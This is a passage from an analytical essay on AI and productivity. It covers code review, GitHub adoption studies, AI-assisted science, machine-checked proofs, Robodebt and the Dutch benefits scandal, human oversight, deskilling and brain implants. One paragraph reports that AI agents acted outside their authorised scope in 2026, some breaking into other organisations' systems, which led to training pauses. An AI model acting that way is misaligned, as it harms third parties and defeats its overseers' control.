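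| Kind of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Approximate change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent | 2.4 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent | 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11 per cent | 32 per cent | 9 times |
| Automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent | 14 times |

People reviewed far more changes, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviews with comments increased only about as fast as the number of reviewers, which suggests that careful reading had not become faster. The theory of weak links predicts this kind of shortage when writing code becomes easy. The company responded to the shortage by requiring less human reading, so its doubled output is not quite comparable to what it produced before.

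The company may have lost little by cutting back human review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers had been catching few serious faults, the cutback was a real saving. But security holes can take longer than two weeks to find, and a count of corrections misses faults that nobody noticed. The evidence supports no more than what He and colleagues conclude, that quality did not suddenly collapse.

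Open-source projects also merge or reject a lot of AI-written code with little recorded discussion. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents also wrote 72 per cent of the recorded review comments. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing number of pull requests leads developers to use AI for reviewing. If so, a firm that uses AI to write code faster may end up using it for review as well, without having planned to.

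### From code written to software used

A merged pull request may never reach a customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to releases. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that edit code while the developer supervises, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

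Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, before most people could have been using the tool without the researchers knowing. The developer from the earlier year had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date, because people often try a new tool when they are busy, and a busy spell could otherwise look like an effect of the tool. They also applied the method to two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan showed no lasting gain, but developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23 per cent more commits. Docker may have helped them, but the result suggests the method could overstate the effect of AI by up to about 23 percentage points.

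All three generations of tools together raised commits by about 180 per cent, but projects worked on by only 50 per cent and releases by 30. To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues describe a chain in which people combine the material from each step with effort of their own, such as reviewing and testing. If the material from one step increases by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the output of the next step increases by a factor of

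(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The model's constants were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. They imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. The table compares the model's predictions with the measured gains and includes its prediction for unlimited code.

| Step | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | All tools, measured |
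|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting point) | Unlimited | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% | About 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 30% |

In this model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, hardly more than autocomplete did. So part of the 30 per cent gain from all the tools together must have come from agents helping with later steps, as Demirer and colleagues also conclude. This supports the optimists' reply to the bottleneck objection, that machines can move on to the next slow step. But the model is simple and assumes that every step responds in the same way.

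Demirer and colleagues obtained the 180 per cent by adding the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 to the effects of the two kinds of agent on people who adopted them in 2025, so they did not observe this gain in any one group. The figure is also an average of individual percentage gains, which gives someone who goes from one commit a week to three as much weight as a full-time professional. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent and the most active quarter 62 per cent. Weighting these groups by how much they usually produce gives a rise of about 70 per cent in total commits, compared with the reported average of 109 per cent.

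Some of the drop between commits and releases may have a similar cause. The figure for releases covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, and they may differ from the rest. Demirer and colleagues found the same decline among developers at different levels of activity, so any such difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The gain in releases was 29 per cent for users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but close to zero for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex.

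About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of these platforms, whether measured by downloads or, for iPhone apps, by ratings. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79 to 86 per cent.

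Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps did not even help people find ones that suited them better, but their figures do not quite show that. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, about a third more new apps would still have reached ten ratings. Users may have spread the same total attention over more apps, some of which suited them better. The app store data also have no comparison group, and they leave out software that firms write for themselves. The figures do show that attention is limited. Even a team that automated every step up to release would have to wait for people to try its product.

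### More papers, written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers that scientists had posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a program to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and counted a scientist as using AI from their first such paper. Compared with similar scientists who showed no sign of using AI, these scientists then posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing. The gain was 53 per cent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

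Some of that gain may come from how the study dates adoption. The program can detect AI use only once an author posts a paper, so the recorded start always falls in a month when the author posted one. People who write more papers also give the program more chances to flag one by mistake. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI use caused the gain. Their data end before more advanced models arrived, so the size of the effect today could be quite different.

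Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with 43 per cent more papers on arXiv and 89 per cent more on bioRxiv. Those with names the researchers classed as Caucasian, working in English-speaking countries, gained between 24 and 46 per cent. Writing in English probably slowed many of the first group, and AI that sped up the writing let them publish research they could already do. This is a plausible case of conversion, and it would make science fairer and faster.

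But the same help makes weak papers harder to recognise. More complex language went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. An editor can therefore no longer take elaborate prose as a rough sign of careful work, and has to spend longer on the argument and the methods. The finding does not mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

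Review of this kind takes a lot of skilled time. Kusumegi and colleagues also studied submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, where 7,243 papers received about 28,000 reports, nearly four each. If submissions rose by 36 per cent, as they did for AI users on arXiv, the organisers would need about 10,000 more reports to maintain that number per paper. The load could grow faster than the number of papers, because authors often send a rejected paper elsewhere. If they keep trying, a paper with a one in two chance of acceptance at each attempt needs two rounds of review on average, and one with a one in four chance needs four.

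Authors and reviewers are mostly the same people, so time saved on writing could go into reviewing. Scientists have little incentive to do this because universities and funders reward publications much more than reviews. A journal could require authors to review papers in proportion to the number they submit, so that the supply of reviewers rises with demand. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest using AI reviewers to look for inconsistent methods and check claims, but they consider the effect on science uncertain.

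### AI methods and the range of topics

AI can also do part of the research itself, such as analysing images or predicting the shape of a protein. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) searched 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025 for such uses. Most of the AI was older than today's language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

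These ratios are much larger than the gains Kusumegi and colleagues found by following the same authors over time. The tools differ, but selection probably explains much of the gap. Scientists with more money, larger datasets or more ambition may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway, like the early adopters at the software company. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists who started their careers in similar positions. This comparison removes some of the difference between users and non-users, but not whatever led one of two similar scientists to choose AI.

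To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers so that those on related subjects sat close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread across the map. Samples of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. Scientists who followed up AI papers also engaged with each other 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which would explain the narrower range of topics.

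Hao and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a contraction of science. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrower range can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5 per cent. If AI lets scientists publish more, the total range could grow while each sample becomes less varied. The finding is better read as a warning about what might happen if most scientists worked this way. According to the theory of the collective brain, a loss of variety slows invention even when each member of the group becomes more productive.

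Searching with language models may instead broaden what people read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to people who came through Google, and found newer and less-cited papers. Kusumegi and colleagues saw similar changes in what AI users cited. Scientists could therefore read more widely while choosing more similar problems. A funder worried about research narrowing would do better to pay for data in neglected areas than to discourage the use of AI.

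### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, checking is the slow step, and machines can do part of it. A proof may take an expert weeks to read, and AI systems can now produce proofs faster than experts can judge them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians assess proofs written by AI. After the first round, team member Mohammed Abouzaid said checking had been difficult because the models made mistakes that no person who understood the terms would make. An expert's sense of where errors usually occur is less useful for finding such mistakes. For the second round, the team planned to hire anonymous reviewers, using grants and donations from AI companies.

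Researchers can also check proofs with a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the ones before. Fatigue and fluent writing can affect a human reviewer's judgment, but they don't affect the kernel's checks. An AI system can also use the kernel to reject its own failed attempts before a person reads them.

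OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the main files contained no placeholders for skipped proof steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. This is useful evidence that the formal proofs are complete, but a blog post does not replace review by specialists.

Even a complete proof may prove the wrong theorem, because the kernel only checks the proof against the statement as written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement matches the original conjecture. If the conjecture is about all whole numbers and the Lean version accidentally covers only the even ones, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem. The error may also be in a definition many lines earlier. The reader has much less to check than before, but checking the rest requires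 a good understanding of the subject.

This arrangement is close to the division of labour Licklider wanted, since people decide what is worth proving and the machine does the laborious part. It removes much of the bottleneck, but only for results that someone has put into Lean. It doesn't identify which correct theorems are important, or help other mathematicians understand the ideas well enough to build on them. A large number of certified results could still overwhelm the people who have to learn from them.

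Few other fields can copy this solution in full. Programmers can run automatic tests, but these cover only the situations somebody thought to include. No program can certify that a new drug is safe by examining the paper about it, because safety depends on what happens to patients.

### Why productivity statistics could miss a real gain

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. As He and colleagues point out, firms' large investments in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s paid off only after they had also reorganised their work and trained their staff. A similar delay with AI would be unsurprising. The software company took about ten months to double its output of pull requests, and it also rebuilt its review system in that time. National accounts would count much of that effort as an ordinary cost, although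 its benefits may come years later.

The gains so far may also be too small to notice. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI adds between $9.6 billion and $14.4 billion a year to the value of coding in the United States. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so even the higher figure is less than 0.05 per cent of output. The estimate is rough and predates the spread of coding agents, but a gain ten times larger would still be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth.

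Productivity statistics can also miss a gain because they depend on prices. Productivity is usually the value of output, adjusted for changes in prices, divided by the hours people work. Suppose AI halves the cost of making an accounting program, and competition forces the seller to cut the price from £100 to £50 for the same program. Statisticians will record unchanged output per copy only if their price index captures the whole fall. If the seller keeps the price at £100 and improves the program, statisticians have to estimate what the improvement is worth. Free software is even harder to count because it has no price, and many of the releases Demirer and colleagues studied came from open-source projects.

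Scientific gains take even longer to appear in measured output. A better theorem or a newly understood protein adds almost nothing until somebody turns it into a product, perhaps decades later, but the hours reviewers spend on weak papers count as work immediately.

None of this shows that a hidden gain exists. Statistics would also stay flat if most of the extra code and papers were of little use, as the app-store figures suggest for many new apps. Comparing firms that adopted the same tools at different times could help to settle the question. If the early adopters earned more per hour worked, after paying for the AI, and kept that lead for several years, the extra activity was producing something customers valued. He and colleagues showed extra activity at the company that doubled its pull requests, but they had no data on its customers or sales.

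## Oversight, skill and dependence where machines are in use

The software company that doubled its output let about a third of its code changes through without human review. If that turns out to be a mistake, its customers can switch to another company, but people who live on a state benefit have no such choice. Australia and the Netherlands both used computers to check benefit payments and, for years, wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. Official inquiries later reconstructed who had known what, and when, so their reports can be used to test the assumption that people stay in control.

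### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover suspected overpayments through a largely automated scheme known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how it worked. The department had long compared the income people declared with the figures employers gave the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an officer to read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

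Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software averages this to $500 for each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she truthfully declared no income. It would calculate a debt, although she owed nothing, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

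Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which officers would have needed 43 years to review at that rate. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

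| When | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy | They warned that averaging might not comply with the law |
| March 2015 | Cabinet | Ministers approved a proposal in which officials had left out averaging and written that no new law was necessary |
| From September 2016 | Staff who dealt with recipients | Managers kept the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters and told officers to send people back to the website |
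| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | Officials gave him a false account of the legal advice, and he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available |
| By mid-2018 | Members of the tribunal that hears appeals | They cancelled individual debts, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors | They wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and nobody asked for a final version |
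| 2019 | The Federal Court | Two recipients challenged their debts, and the government gave way in the second case |

Most of those who saw the problem lacked the power to end the scheme. The lawyers could only advise, and a tribunal member could cancel only the debt she was reviewing. The department could stop the scheme at any time. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements and restarted it after the Ombudsman's report. Wiener worried about operators who notice a mistake too late. Here, the press and welfare groups had described the mistake in detail within about four months of the full launch, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

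The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people trusted the system's output partly because they dislike uncertainty. This may be true of some staff, but it can't explain why officials hid legal advice.

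The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. Engineers could have fixed these faults, but the debts would still have been unlawful because averaging was part of the design. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the system followed fixed business rules, which a clerk could have applied by hand. It had not learned to behave in ways its makers did not expect. Automation added scale and removed anyone who might notice that a particular debt made no sense. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

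The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts, but this could not undo the years of fear and hardship.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, staff decided every case the computer selected, yet thousands of families still suffered serious harm. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of parliament's first inquiry into the scandal, traces much of the damage to a law that took effect in 2005. The government had rejected advice to include a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. It argued, in effect, that the tax administration, which paid the benefits, should work like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

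The tax administration then chose the harshest reading of the law. Suppose a parent received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000, but paid only €500 of her €1,000 share. Under this "all or nothing" approach, she had to repay the whole €9,000. In 2009 the government's legal adviser had argued for treating each case on its merits and saw room for a partial allowance, though he thought the strict reading could also be argued. The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019.

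In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits from fake addresses, and ministers demanded a tougher line on fraud. The tax administration got €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. It stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare organisation, and it assumed without any supporting figures that 80 per cent of a group were in the wrong. Officials also refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan because they judged that the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, which could mean no more than reporting late that childcare had ended.

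From April 2013, a self-learning model ranked applications for Dutch rent and childcare benefits every month by their risk of error, and staff examined those at the top. The model used nationality as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority judged discriminatory in 2020. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of what happened to the people the model selected, found that staff examined nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Applicants lodged 3,700 objections, about one for every 25 applications. So few objections might mean that the decisions were mostly right under the rules, or that people didn't know how to contest them.

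The study then compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the benefit was large. When a parent did not fully answer a request for information, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the first group and 14 of 197 in the second. Staff therefore did not treat the people selected by the model worse than others, but in both groups most parents who had not answered in full got no reminder before officials acted. Employees of the benefits office did the sampling, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone.

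The harsh treatment thus came from the law and its managers, but the model influenced who received it. An earlier analysis had found that the people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected have been recognised as victims of the wider benefits scandal.

Officials missed several chances to correct this. In 2014 the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which would have been €500 in the example, but the ministry responsible for childcare did not want a change. In March 2017 an internal memo set out the tax administration's errors in one group of cases and argued for compensation, but nobody passed it to the responsible minister. The National Ombudsman criticised the handling of the same cases that August, but for almost two years ministers treated them as an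 isolated incident.

The end of the risk model is even less reassuring. According to a letter to parliament in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, the tax administration stopped using it in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers formally abolished the model in July 2020 for breaking data protection rules, and approved the required assessment of its risks in March 2021, over a year after it was last used.

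### Requiring a person to check

Many governments now respond to the dangers of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed that staff must be free to use their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word. A restriction on solely automated decisions might have covered Robodebt's online phase, but it would not have covered the Dutch model, because staff made every decision.

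Green argues that most reviewers can't do what these policies expect of them. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and so keep more people in jail. A right to ask for human review after the event helps only those who know about it and can wait. Green also objects that a human check makes a bad system easier to adopt, and lets its makers and managers blame a junior employee when it fails.

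Experiments since then mostly support his doubts. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on hiring and lending. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the first group would have scored about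 62 per cent on those cases, which suggests they resisted much of the bad advice but far from all of it.

Reviewers can succeed, however, when they have other information to check the machine against. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. Green acknowledges this case as an exception. The study covers one county and errors that other information could expose, but it suggests that the information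 reviewers have matters as much as their formal right to disagree.

Green would move the main check to before an algorithm is adopted. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win approval after public review. Robodebt shows a weakness in this proposal, since officials willing to mislead Cabinet could also write a misleading justification, though publication would make that harder to get away with. Welfare groups explained what was wrong with averaging almost as soon as they saw its results, and they could have done so in 2015 if the department had published the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, providing a clear way to seek review, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. According to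 Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government has accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

A reviewer also needs to be good at the work she reviews, and relying on the machine may make her worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per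 cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a large fall, about a fifth, among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of it, and it covered only 19 doctors and a few months. It also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or were just less attentive. A doctor who is used to the machine's prompts may look less carefully without them, and might recover in a week if she had to.

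Learners are at greater risk because they have no skill to recover. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than those who had only their notes and books, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did far better in practice than those with only notes and books, and about the same in the exam.

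A later trial found a similar loss in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz soon afterwards, while those who could not averaged 67 per cent. Both trials tested people almost immediately, so neither measured the effects over a career.

Some would reply that losing a skill is harmless as long as the tool is always there. Few people can do long division quickly, and accounting has not suffered. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) makes a careful version of this argument. It points out that writing and calculation aids have often reorganised people's abilities without weakening them overall, and locates the danger in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over judgement without taking on a new role.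 It is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the example of long division partly supports the reply.

Suppose a doctor finds growths in 28 per cent of patients on her own and in 32 per cent with AI. After relying on AI for a while, she finds them in only 22 per cent without it. Compared with never having used it, she gains 4 percentage points when the tool works and loses 6 when it doesn't. On average, she still finds growths in more patients unless the tool is unavailable more than 40 per cent of the time, which is far more than ordinary outages would cause.

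An average does not show whether outages affect everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals went back to paper. They managed because the disruption was short and their staff could still do much of the work by hand. In a society where nobody could do that work by hand, the same outage would have done far more damage, however rare it was.

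Errors are a more serious problem for the reply than outages, which everyone notices. If a bad update makes a tool miss more growths, the tool still seems to the doctor to be working normally, and only her own skill would reveal the change. Calculators avoid this problem because they almost never give a wrong answer. The reply therefore holds for tools that are nearly always right or whose results someone can check independently, and most uses of AI in medicine or government do not yet meet that standard.

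### Stopping a system that people depend on

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported a further pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards.

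These pauses are evidence of control, because the companies accepted delays in a fierce competition. But the pauses came after the agents had acted, and the companies themselves decided when to stop and on what terms to restart. Most importantly, pausing a training run does not leave claimants waiting for money. Robodebt was easy to pause for the same reason, since nobody goes hungry when a government stops collecting debts. A government that switched off the system that pays benefits would hurt the people it was trying to protect, unless staff could take over the work at once.

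Governments are now using language models in their work. Australian agencies at every level increasingly use chatbots and similar systems, often to deal with the public. In 2025 British officials first used Consult, a tool built on language models, in a live consultation. It sorted more than 2,000 responses on the regulation of cosmetic procedures into themes, and civil servants also checked the responses themselves. Departments can still go back to doing work like this without the tool, because the staff who used to read the responses have not forgotten how. Going back will become harder if departments stop hiring people to do the work.

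Some governments require a fallback when software helps to decide individual cases. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when the likely effect on people is high, as Green notes, and requires contingency plans or backup systems in case the software is unavailable. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop using systems that fall short, unless a senior official grants a waiver. These written requirements do not show how many agencies could carry on without the software.

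Language models also make one of the Royal Commission's remedies less useful. An outsider could find the flaw in Robodebt by reading a single rule, but nobody can read a language model's reasons for a recommendation that way. Auditors would have to run the model on many staged cases and compare the results with what the law requires. The agency would also need enough trained people to take over if the model failed. Robodebt's managers had not planned for that, and when the online system proved unworkable, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. To review 20,000 cases a week the way its officers used to review 20,000 a year, it would have needed about fifty times as many officers.

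## Brain implants as a closer form of coupling

The officers who once checked Australian benefit files could never have kept pace with Robodebt's software. Some technologists want to close this kind of gap by making people faster. A brain-computer interface could in principle send a person's decision to a machine without the delay of speaking or typing. These technologists argue that people with such a link could keep up with AI and so keep control of it.

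Implants have helped a few paralysed people hold conversations and use computers. It is much less certain that they could make a healthy person faster, and a faster person would not necessarily have more control.

### The argument for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, fears that smarter machines could leave people in the position of gorillas, which survive in small parts of a world run by another species. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his long-term aim for Neuralink as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", which he hopes would also stop intelligence from becoming a monopoly. He sees slow human output as the obstacle. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes him as saying, "We have a bandwidth problem." According to Fortune (2024), he thinks that for an AI system able to send terabits a second, communicating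 with a person who manages a few bits would be "like talking to a tree". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he imagined implants reaching 100 bits a second, then a thousand, and perhaps a million within five years.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cares more about delay and effort than about the volume of data. He expects somebody to build a superintelligent machine eventually, and doubts that people using handheld tools could compete with it. An implant might cut the exchange between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. People could then take part in each step of a plan, and would have less reason to hand the whole plan to a machine. CryptoSlate reports that he worries such changes could be irreversible and give more power to people who already have it. He would prefer a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work,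 but still considers machines tied closely to human users less risky than independent ones.

Musk's own figures show that people could not keep up through a faster link alone. A machine that sends a terabit a second is 100 billion times faster than a person who sends ten bits. If an implant raised the person's rate to a megabit a second, the machine would still be a million times faster.

Buterin's version avoids that problem, but it depends on how much of the delay comes from the link between person and machine. If a supervisor reads about a proposed payment for 30 seconds and takes 3 seconds to type her answer, an implant that sent the answer instantly would let her handle 10 per cent more payments. A faster link would help far more with tasks such as steering a robot arm, where a person makes many small corrections a second with little deliberation.

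### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's first reason for doubting implants is the risk of surgery. An operation can cause bleeding, infection or mental decline, and electrodes can move out of place. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person could get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body.

Eyes and ears also take in a great deal already. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, and much of the brain interprets what arrives. This is a stronger objection to using implants to load knowledge into the brain than to Musk's argument, which is mainly about getting thoughts out.

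Bostrom also argues that faster delivery does not speed up understanding. Someone who received a 300-page report in a second would still need hours to think it through. If the implant did the thinking as well, the person would receive its conclusions without having worked through the report.

Each brain also represents ideas in its own way, so a pattern copied from one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about skills. A pianist's brain activity has come to suit her own hands and muscles through years of correcting mistakes, so another person would still have to practise even if a device could reproduce it. This objection is much weaker against an implant that types, because software can learn to turn one patient's signals into words that other people already understand.

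### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister quantify Bostrom's point about limits inside the brain, estimating that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits a second is equivalent to choosing one of about a thousand equally likely actions every second.

Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute:

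2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Each character of English text adds only about 1 bit of information, because a reader can often guess the next letter. A 32-key keyboard would carry 5 bits a keystroke if every key were equally likely. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

The fingers do not seem to be the main limit. A speaker narrating at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second, calculated by the same method. In blindfold contests, a player studies a Rubik's cube, covers his eyes and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second before making any moves. Players tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, which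 suggests that their hands are not what slows them down.

If the estimate is right, Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the limit.

Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister list rates from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They also include a measurement of 39 for speech, three times the figure for narration, so the estimate depends partly on how much of language one treats as predictable.

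The estimate leaves out a lot of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he thought that unconscious processes such as walking might run at much higher rates. Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes implants, gives an example. Describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each, ten times a second takes

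14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

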